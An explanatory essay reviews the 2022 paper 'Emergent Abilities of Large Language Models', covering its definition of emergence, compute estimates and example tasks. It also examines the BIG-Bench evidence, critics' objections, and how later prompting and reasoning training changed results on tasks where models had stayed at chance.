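# "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei, Tay, Bommasani et al., 2022)

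## What does the paper mean by an emergent ability?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if small language models lack it, larger ones have it, and the small models' scores don't predict that it will appear. This survey and position paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in August 2022, argues that some abilities fit this definition. Its sixteen authors, from Google Research, Stanford University, UNC Chapel Hill and DeepMind, trained no models of their own and instead gathered results that other groups had reported for models of different sizes.

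A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a 13B model has 13 billion of them. The paper's main measure of scale is training FLOPs, the total number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to train a model.

By 2022, researchers knew that a language model's cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct next token, falls predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss follows a power law. With enough data, it is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Similar formulas hold for data and compute. Developers can use these scaling laws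 to estimate a large model's loss before training it, and emergent abilities attracted attention because they seemed hard to predict in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still lists them among the phenomena that test the limits of these smooth trends, along with inverse scaling (larger models doing worse) and grokking (sudden generalisation late in training).

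Many of the paper's examples rely on few-shot prompting, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) explored at length with OpenAI's GPT-3. A user puts some solved examples into the model's input, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Given "What is 98 plus 45? 143. What is 556 plus 497?", a model that can add continues with 1053. Brown and colleagues typically gave between 10 and 100 examples. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task. Any ability that appears under few-shot prompting therefore comes from general training on text.

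### Where the idea came from

The paper's notion of emergence goes back to physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone can start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that we cannot understand large aggregates through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and used a series of molecules as one example. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often, and phosphorus trifluoride does so at no measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts. Sugar molecules made by living organisms all keep the same handedness, although the underlying laws favour neither hand.

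In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a plain-language summary of the paper, Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani, two of the paper's sixteen authors, credit Anderson's essay with popularising the concept of emergence, although Anderson never used the word in the essay.

Steinhardt (2022) applied the argument to machine learning in a January blog post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely sets off a nuclear reaction. Division of labour develops gradually as human populations grow, but Steinhardt still counted it as emergence.

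A month later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed that a model's loss over a broad range of text improves predictably while its performance on a specific task can jump, a tension that the emergence paper would take up. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gave the example of three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6B parameters got under 1% of problems right, the 13B model 8% and the 175B model 80%. Ganguli and colleagues argued that both patterns can hold because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes slowly. They compared this to the weather, where single days are harder to forecast than seasonal averages.

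### The definition, part by part

Wei and colleagues narrowed this general idea to one they could apply to published results. They define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They conclude from this definition that nobody can predict such an ability just by extending the trend of the smaller models' scores.

On the few-shot tasks, an ability counts as absent when a model scores about as well as it would by guessing. That is 25% on questions with four options, and 0% on arithmetic where the model must write out the answer. The paper acknowledges that "near-random" leaves room for judgement. Absence also depends on which models exist. Google's LaMDA family starts at 2.1 million parameters, but its PaLM family has only three sizes, 8, 62 and 540 billion, so the "smaller models" in one family can be larger than most models in another.

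An ability counts as present once a model scores well above chance, though the model may still be far from reliable. Wei and colleagues add that an ability can emerge and then plateau before reaching the desired performance.

The failure of extrapolation is the part that gives the definition its interest, and the word "thus" presents it as a consequence of the other two. Whether it is one depends on how "absent" is understood. GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, make a good test, because Wei and colleagues themselves say that this ability is not necessarily emergent, its curve being smooth and predictable. Brown and colleagues report few-shot scores that climb steadily from 7% for the 125M model, through 42% at 2.7B, to 71% at 175B. Now suppose that someone counts the ability as present once a model gets half the questions right. Every GPT-3 model up to 2.7B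 lacks it and every model from 6.7B has it, so the first two parts of the definition hold. The third does not. A straight line through the five smaller models' scores, against the logarithm of their size, predicts about 52% at 6.7B, and the actual score was 51.6%. (Over longer distances the method does worse: a line through the seven smaller models predicts about 88% for the 175B model, which is 17 points too high.)

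Wei et al. avoid this counterexample by defining absence as performance at chance. If every smaller model scores at chance, extending their curve predicts more chance performance and misses the later rise. This justifies the "thus", but only for predictions that extend the curve of the same score. Small models could still show other signs of the later ability, and whether a finer score would reveal them became the main dispute about the paper.

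Later uses of the term have relied mostly on the third part of the definition, that the ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 blog post answering critics, Wei describes performance that falls over several model sizes and then shoots up as a great example of emergence. The smaller models in such a case may already have some of the ability, but Wei counts it as emergent because extrapolating from them would have given the wrong prediction.

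### How the paper measures scale

The paper plots performance against training FLOPs, and in an appendix against the number of parameters. A simple estimate connects the two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of 6 by counting the operations for each token. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token.

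For the 13B version of GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²². For PaLM 540B, with 780 billion tokens, it is 6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴, about a hundred times more. The figures that Wei and colleagues list agree closely with the formula:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | FLOPs listed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
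| GPT-3 | 13B | 300B | 2.34 × 10²² | 2.31 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 300B | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280B | 325B | 5.46 × 10²³ | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.34T | 5.63 × 10²³ | 5.63 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540B | 780B | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 2.53 × 10²⁴ |

The paper's list also contains an error. It gives 2.65 × 10²² FLOPs for Anthropic's 52B model, less than for the company's 12B model. With 850 billion tokens, the formula gives a figure ten times as high for the 52B model.

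The formula shows why the two sets of plots look so alike. Developers mostly trained every model in a family on the same amount of text. Each GPT-3 model saw 300 billion tokens, and each PaLM model saw 780 billion. With D fixed, FLOPs are proportional to parameters, so the two axes differ only by a constant factor. The paper has no plots against data size because most families would form a single vertical line. LaMDA is a partial exception. Between its 29B and 137B models, parameters grow less than fivefold and tokens grow fivefold, so training compute rises by a factor of 24. A jump between those two models therefore looks much more abrupt on a parameter axis than on a FLOPs axis, and readers can't tell from the plot whether size or data caused it.

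Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from DeepMind, compare very differently when scale is measured in training FLOPs than when it is measured in parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 7B models of both families score near chance and the largest models score far above it. The two largest models used almost the same number of training FLOPs, but Chinchilla has the ability with a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

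Mixture-of-experts models pull the measures apart in the other direction. Each token passes through only some of the network's parameters, so a model such as Google's Switch Transformer can have more than a trillion of them and still need relatively few operations. Wei and colleagues conclude that no single number captures scale and that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables. (They also tried a measure based on how well a model predicts general text.)

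Wei et al. also warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of that ability. Better data, a different architecture or an improved training method may later produce the same ability in a smaller model. A threshold of 10²² FLOPs therefore describes what the models of the time could do and should not be treated as a requirement of the task.

### Objections to the definition

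The linguist Tal Linzen pointed out that the definition is trivially true if "small" is small enough. A model with one or two parameters will perform at chance on nearly everything, so every ability that any model has would count as emergent, including answering TriviaQA questions. In the 2023 post, Wei agrees and says it could be good to set a threshold for "small", but doubts that many people press the objection. I think the objection matters more than that suggests, because without a stated lower bound, which abilities count as emergent depends on which models a company chose to train.

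A related objection is that abilities appear to jump only because the tested models are far apart in size. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess and one with 1,000,001 to answer 90% of questions correctly, so with enough intermediate models any jump would become a slope. Wei accepts this in principle but replies that such finely spaced model families do not exist. Even a smooth curve, he adds, can stay flat up to some size and then rise, and the rise still could not be predicted from the flat part. This seems right, and it fits Anderson's physics, where transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

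Other critics object to the paper's use of the word "emergent". Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls the definition "too phenomenological" in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* because it describes the shape of a graph and leaves out what happens inside the network. Havlík imagines a world in which people only ever build very large models. Without small models for comparison, nobody there could call an ability emergent in the paper's sense, yet the abilities would arise in the same way. Havlík would rather treat emergence as a general feature of deep networks, whose abilities come from many simple units acting together. But if that holds for everything a network learns, the term no longer distinguishes three-digit addition from trivia, which is the difference Wei and colleagues wanted to name. In the public review of their paper, they insisted that many abilities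 are not emergent: some improve smoothly, some get worse with scale, and some never rise above chance.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on complex-systems science to set a more demanding standard. It says a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden. Sudden improvement isn't enough to establish it either, since a computer program that works only once its last component is in place also improves all at once. The paper adds that training adjusts every part of a language model to fit a vast body of human text, while nothing comparable happens to the molecules in a fluid,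 so a new skill may simply be something the training put in.

The argument does not undermine the paper's observations, since a score can be hard to forecast whatever one calls it. But it does weaken an inference that the reference to Anderson invites, that a jump on a graph reveals a reorganisation inside the model. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to show that, and the paper relies only on scores.

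### What the authors concluded about further scaling

The abstract exists in two versions that differ on what emergence means for future models. In the arXiv preprint, the existence of emergence "implies" that additional scaling could further expand what language models can do. In the journal version, it "raises the question" of whether additional scaling could do so. The journal's wording is better supported. The past appearance of new abilities is some reason to expect more, but it doesn't settle the matter, and the authors note that hardware may limit further growth and that models may never master tasks too far from anything in their training data. In his 2023 post, Wei nevertheless makes the stronger claim that further scaling can be expected to bring out more emergent abilities.

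"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" leaves four questions open: whether more scaling will produce more emergent abilities, whether models can gain them without it, why the jumps occur and whether anyone can predict them, and whether risks emerge in the same way.

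## Which tasks did it report as emergent, and how good is the evidence?

The paper's central evidence is a figure with eight graphs, each showing how models of different sizes score on one few-shot task. Four of the tasks come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and the rest come from separate publications.

### The eight tasks

One of the four BIG-Bench tasks is arithmetic: adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 and LaMDA score near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then start to improve at 13B parameters for GPT-3 and 68B for LaMDA. The other three tasks are transliterating words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, unscrambling the letters of a word, and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues write that these abilities emerge "at around the same model scale", which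 is rather loose. In a companion list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei names GPT-3 175B as the first model to manage transliteration, LaMDA 137B as the first for unscrambling, and PaLM 62B as the first for Persian. Scale alone doesn't explain the Persian result, since LaMDA 137B used nearly twice as much compute as PaLM 62B and failed. Wei and colleagues credit PaLM's training data as well as its size.

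Guessing scores zero in arithmetic, so an ability can count as present at a very low score. The paper's table of emergent abilities lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 13B, which got less than 10% of the problems right. It lists four- and five-digit problems as emerging in the 175B model, for which Brown and colleagues report accuracy of about 25% and 10%. Yet Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describe GPT-3's addition curve as flat up to 13B and jumping after that. The model does seem to calculate its answers rather than recall them. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and the model made mistakes typical of attempted calculation, such as failing to carry a 1.

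The evidence on unscrambling is less consistent. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on five types of letter puzzle they had designed, with 100 solved examples in the prompt, and found that scores mostly grew smoothly with model size. The BIG-Bench graphs use two examples, and the number of examples can greatly affect scores. When the puzzle was a word with its letters cycled round, GPT-3 175B solved 4% with no examples, 22% with one and 38% with a hundred.

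TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that people tend to answer wrongly. One question is about the smallest country of at least one square mile. The answer is Nauru, but Vatican City is a tempting wrong option. DeepMind's paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), gives the numbers behind the graph. With ten examples in the prompt, Gopher models of 1.4B, 7.1B and 280B parameters scored 22.0%, 22.9% and 43.7%, where guessing would give 22.6%. With no examples they scored 21.7%, 23.0% and 29.5%, so about two thirds of the jump came from examples that only the largest model could use well. With a different prompt that didn't show the answer options, scores rose gradually with model size, from 22.5% to 25.3% to 27.3%.

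GPT-3 never rises above chance on TruthfulQA, a test of how models repeat human falsehoods, but that result means little because the test's creators picked questions that GPT-3 got wrong. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the test, reports that performance starts improving with size again among the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

The next graph shows results for grounded conceptual mappings, a task about directions in a text grid. According to *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), the prompt gives examples of some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model has to generalize to others, such as south, west and southwest. Only the largest GPT-3 model beats chance.

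Of the tasks reported as emergent, MMLU has the most questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) assembled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams. GPT-3 scored 25.9% at 2.7B parameters, 24.9% at 6.7B, 26.0% at 13B and 43.9% at 175B. Gopher later reached 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, while the 7B models in both families stayed near 25%. The test set has more than 14,000 questions, so luck can't explain gains of this size.

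Wei and colleagues suggest that answering knowledge questions across so many subjects might require a model above this threshold, at least without access to outside documents. The original MMLU paper already contained a counterexample, an 11B model called UnifiedQA that was fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%, higher than GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters.

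In September 2021, 73 forecasters expected a large rise in MMLU scores but underestimated its speed. On average, they predicted that the best score would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure in March 2022.

### Word in Context

The last of the eight tasks, Word in Context (WiC), is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing gets 50%. GPT-3 175B scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 examples in its prompt, and Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without much success. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two sentences.

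According to Wei and colleagues, the GPT-3 team suggested two possible causes. GPT-3 reads text from left to right, so its representation of a word can't draw on what follows, and it was trained to predict the next token instead of filling in missing passages. The team proposed a model of similar size that reads in both directions as a remedy. This was a reasonable guess at the time, since BERT-Large, a far smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning on the task.

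Google then trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right. Its 540B version, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored well above chance when given a single example. So the proposed change wasn't necessary, although it might still have helped at a smaller size. Wei and colleagues cite the case to warn against concluding from a flat curve that scaling has failed.

Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model that Wei and colleagues didn't plot, fills part of the gap between GPT-3 and PaLM. It has 530B parameters, nearly as many as PaLM. Hoffmann and colleagues put its training text at around 300 billion tokens, which implies roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs, three times GPT-3's compute and 40% of PaLM's. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 51.25% with one example, against 48.6% for GPT-3. If the model families are comparable, this result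 supports a late rise in performance and suggests that a high parameter count alone wasn't enough.

With several examples in the prompt, however, GPT-3 scored 55.3% and Megatron-Turing 58.5%, which looks more like gradual improvement. Wei and colleagues discount the GPT-3 score because it comes from the development set and did not hold up on the test set.

### How far apart are the models?

For each task, the table gives the first model to score above chance, according to the paper or Wei's list, and compares its training compute with that of the next smaller model in its family.

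| Task | First model above chance | Training FLOPs | Compute compared with next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 2 times |
| | LaMDA 68B | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| Phonetic transliteration | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| Word unscrambling | LaMDA 137B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| Persian questions | PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 8 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
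| Grounded conceptual mappings | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| | Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| | Chinchilla 70B | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

Two neighbouring points can show that the smaller model lacked the ability and the larger one had it, but not where the threshold lies or whether performance rose suddenly between them. For Chinchilla, the threshold could be anywhere in a 66-fold range of compute.

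TriviaQA scores rose smoothly across the GPT-3 family, by about 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The equivalent rise on MMLU was 16 points for GPT-3, about 21 for Gopher and 23 for Chinchilla. On average, then, the MMLU "jumps" are about as steep as the TriviaQA curve, which the paper describes as predictable. The true rise may be much steeper somewhere between the model sizes tested, but nobody trained the models that would show it. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose much faster, by more than 60 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 13B and 175B models.

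The case for emergence on MMLU depends on scores staying flat before they rise. GPT-3's scores do stay flat across the three smaller models, but those models cover only a fivefold range of compute. The paper's claim that no model improved smoothly on arithmetic, MMLU or WiC goes beyond this evidence. Its best support is the LaMDA curves, because that family has 13 sizes and its arithmetic scores stay near zero while compute grows several thousandfold, then rise within a fivefold range.

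In 2023, Wei answered the objection about sparse data points by pointing to flat stretches like these. He added that GPT-4's loss on some evaluations was predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the compute. Testing the second claim requires models closely spaced in compute, and most of the families in the figure don't have them.

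Critics also objected that the graphs show compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step multiplies the compute, and said the curves would look smooth on a linear one. Wei replotted the arithmetic graph on a linear axis, and the spike between GPT-3's 7B and 13B models was still there, though harder to read. He argued that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers scale models by multiplication. PaLM's sizes go up about eightfold at a time and LaMDA's about twofold. Critics also complained that the paper expects straight lines on such a plot, and Wei replied that the shape stays the same when the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis too.

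These replies seem sufficient for the points they address. Changing the axis doesn't affect which models score at chance, but the missing models still leave gaps in the data.

### Sorting 210 BIG-Bench tasks

To find out how common emergence is, two of the paper's co-authors went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks and classified each curve by hand:

| Label | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 |
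| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat (no model better than chance) | 45 |
| Other | 40 |

The labellers set no numerical cutoff for "near-random", but they agreed on every task they called emergent. They also published all the labels, so others can check them against different models. Gopher's scores support some of the labels and not others. On figure-of-speech detection, which was labelled emergent, Gopher's score rises from 12.7% at 7.1B parameters to 52.7% at 280B. On questions about Hindu mythology, which was also labelled emergent, its six models score 19%, 24%, 28%, 30%, 37% and 80%. The last increase is large, but scores were already rising across the smaller models.

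The "other" group includes BIG-Bench's plain arithmetic task, which did emerge, but at 1B parameters, too early for either emergent category. It also includes TruthfulQA, as a task on which models beat chance without any correlation with scale, even though TruthfulQA is one of the figure's eight examples of emergence. The figure uses Gopher's scores, while the labels use BIG-Bench's results for GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, so whether TruthfulQA counts as emergent depends on which models are tested.

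No kind of task clearly stood out. BIG-Bench's contributors tagged their tasks with keywords, and the keywords with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the first examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, so I think the ranking is weak evidence that emergence is more common in some kinds of task than others.

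The pattern is clearer across MMLU's subjects. Gopher and Chinchilla gained most in social science and humanities, and least in science and mathematics, between their 7B models and their largest ones. GPT-3 fits this pattern only partly, because from 13B to 175B it gained 25 points in social science but only 14 in humanities, close to its 12 in science and mathematics.

Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities draws heavily on this sorting. It has the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training methods. More than a third of the entries are therefore subjects from one exam rather than independent discoveries. Many entries also depend on success at a single model size. Of the 118 from BIG-Bench and MMLU, Wei lists 92 as first emerging in GPT-3 175B, LaMDA 137B, Chinchilla 70B or PaLM 540B. Each of these is the largest model in its family, so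 the family's curve has no second point above chance. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, add that for most of the 137, researchers have yet to test for a mechanism inside the network that would explain the ability.

### What happened to the flat tasks?

Wei and colleagues called tasks that models couldn't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". Some of the 45 flat tasks, like recognising images written out as characters, were an odd fit for a text model. Others needed several steps of reasoning. Models got steadily better at tracking the state of a chess game, for instance, but none could find checkmate in one move more often than by chance.

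Six of the 45 reappear in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that later became a standard test of reasoning. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains the selection: the tasks had to have simple scoring and a human baseline, and the best reported model had to fall short of the average human rater. Four of the six have a well-documented later history:

- Web of lies gives a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, and asks whether the last person is truthful.
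- Tracking shuffled objects describes people swapping items in pairs and asks who ends up with what.
- Navigate asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. Gopher scored between 48% and 52% at all six sizes, from 44M to 280B.
- Multistep arithmetic asks for the value of a longer expression.

The first big improvement came from prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include intermediate steps, so the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With this method OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had already suggested that the technique helps most on hard multi-step tasks where a large model's scaling curve is flat. By October 2022, two months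 after the emergence paper appeared in its journal, models were close to 100% on web of lies, according to *LiveBench* (2024). (*LiveBench* also mentions concerns that BIG-Bench questions leaked into GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4 came out later.)

Prompt wording alone could change a score substantially. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Google's PaLM 2-L got 37.5% on held-out questions from the navigate task with no added instruction, 62% with "Let's think step by step" and 75% with an instruction that another model had found by trial and error. The same approach didn't improve a related Google model's score on multistep arithmetic, which stayed below 20%.

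By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% overall on BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) therefore replaced every task with a much harder one testing similar skills. Its results help separate the effect of model size from that of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, the last three models had this training and the first three did not. Scores are percentages.

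| Harder version of | Guessing | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 | 73.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 49.5 |
| Navigate | 5.2 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 48.5 |
| Web of lies | 5.5 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 29.5 | 43.0 |

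On multistep arithmetic, making Gemma nearly seven times larger raised its score by only 1.5 points. A Qwen model slightly bigger than the larger Gemma, but trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, scored 36%. The models come from different developers, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the difference is too large for size to explain. Reasoning training didn't help on every task. Both DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen model did worse than guessing on shuffled objects. Kazemi and colleagues found that such scores mostly came from models that ran out of output space and began producing nonsense before they reached an answer.

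The absolute scores are low partly because the team kept making each task harder until two of Google's own models scored below 70% on it. The scores also date from February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, another of the flat tasks, the solver must work out the rule behind a few coloured grids. Now called ARC-AGI, it is used to test frontier models, and Berti and colleagues warn that any score they cite for it will soon be out of date.

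Size did contribute, since Kazemi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to improve most over the smaller Flash-Lite on many-step reasoning and applying algorithms. But the gains from reasoning training were clearer. They were mostly in counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms, with little improvement in humour, sarcasm or judgements about causes. The Gopher team had written in 2021 that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. For these four tasks, that prediction was more accurate than the hope that flat performance would eventually improve with more compute.

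## Which methods helped only large models, and did the size thresholds hold?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which brought the first big gains on the flat tasks, is itself on the paper's list of emergent abilities. It belongs to the second category, which contains 13 prompting and training methods that don't help, or do harm, until the model is large enough. Several of the paper's size thresholds were soon lowered as smaller models reached the same abilities, though the reduction in training compute was often smaller than the reduction in parameters.

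The second category uses the word "ability" more loosely. On a few-shot task, a model lacks the ability if it does no better than guessing. A method is judged by the difference between the same model's scores with and without it, so a small model may already do the task fairly well. The method's effect on large models still can't be predicted by extrapolating from small ones. Anyone who had tried chain-of-thought prompting only on models up to 8B parameters would have concluded that it lowers scores.

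### Four methods and their thresholds

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* illustrates the method with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained an ordinary solved example, the model incorrectly answered 27. When the example spelled out its steps, the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The team wrote eight step-by-step examples for maths problems and tried them on models including LaMDA, at sizes from 422M to 137B parameters. Small models produced fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with standard prompting.

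The content of the reasoning steps mattered. When models instead wrote a row of dots the same length as the equation they needed, they scored about the same as with standard prompting. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The team also read 50 of LaMDA 137B's correct solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and found sound reasoning in 48 of them.

Published thresholds for chain-of-thought prompting differ. Wei and colleagues put it at about 10²³ FLOPs, the figure in the Stanford HAI summary is 10²², and Wei and Tay describe substantial gains at 10²⁴. The first two figures may both come from the gap between LaMDA 8B, which used about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the next model tested, LaMDA 68B, which used 1.2 × 10²³. The benefit could begin anywhere in that 18-fold range. The third figure describes PaLM 540B, which solved 57% of GSM8K, and is weak evidence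 of where the benefit starts.

Instruction fine-tuning trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can follow instructions for a new task without solved examples. In Google's experiments with a version called FLAN, this training made models with 8B parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only those with at least 68B parameters (1.3 × 10²³ training FLOPs).

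A scratchpad resembles a chain of thought, except that the model learns to write the intermediate steps through fine-tuning. On eight-digit addition, scratchpads helped from about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, over a thousand times less than the threshold for chain-of-thought prompting. The paper's table of abilities gives that model 40M parameters, while its list of models gives the same compute to a 57M model. Both sizes are far below 100B parameters, so Berti and colleagues are mistaken in saying that scratchpads help only above that size. Chain-of-thought prompting was tested on a different task, varied word problems, but its higher threshold may also come partly from the difficulty of learning from a prompt. A prompted model has to pick up the idea from eight examples, whereas a scratchpad model practises one fixed procedure during training.

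The fourth method concerns calibration, meaning how well a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. Researchers at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They compared this with the more standard approach of using the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Asking about truth worked better only in the largest model, which has 52B parameters. The paper's table of abilities gives this model's compute correctly, as 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, but its list of models does not.

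The table of abilities has nine more entries in this category:

| Method | What it does | First model to benefit | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book fact checking | Supplies evidence along with the claim | Gopher 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Ask me anything prompting | Combines answers from several reworded prompts | EleutherAI 6B | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Differentiable search index | Trains the model to find documents from memory | T5 11B | 3.3 × 10²² |
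| Self-consistency | Samples several chains of thought and takes the majority answer | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought on StrategyQA | Applies it to yes-or-no questions that need several facts | PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Multilingual chain of thought | Applies it to problems in other languages | PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Least-to-most prompting | Splits a problem into easier ones | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
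| Zero-shot chain of thought | Asks for steps without giving examples | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Explanations in prompts | Adds an explanation after each example's answer | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |

Six of the 13 methods are versions of chain-of-thought prompting or build on it, so they are not independent evidence. For five of the 13, the first model to benefit was also the largest in its family, so there is no second model to confirm the gain.

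### Could smaller models do the same?

Wei and colleagues expected the size thresholds to fall and already had examples. Shortly after the FLAN result, another team got similar instruction-following from an 11B T5 model. T5 has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output, and such models usually do better after fine-tuning than models with only a decoder. OpenAI then trained a 1.3B InstructGPT model partly on human feedback, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models. The T5 result is more comparable to FLAN's because both measured accuracy on unseen tasks, while InstructGPT's raters judged helpfulness.

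PaLM 62B did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, including logic grid puzzles, spotting anachronisms and understanding metaphors. It has about a third of GPT-3's parameters, but it was trained on 2.6 times as much text and so used 92% as much compute. Compared with GPT-3, the threshold fell much more in parameters than in compute. More text can't be the whole explanation, since LaMDA 137B was trained on nearly as much as PaLM. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data or its way of splitting numbers into digits may have helped, but nobody tested these differences one at a time because that would have taken too much compute.

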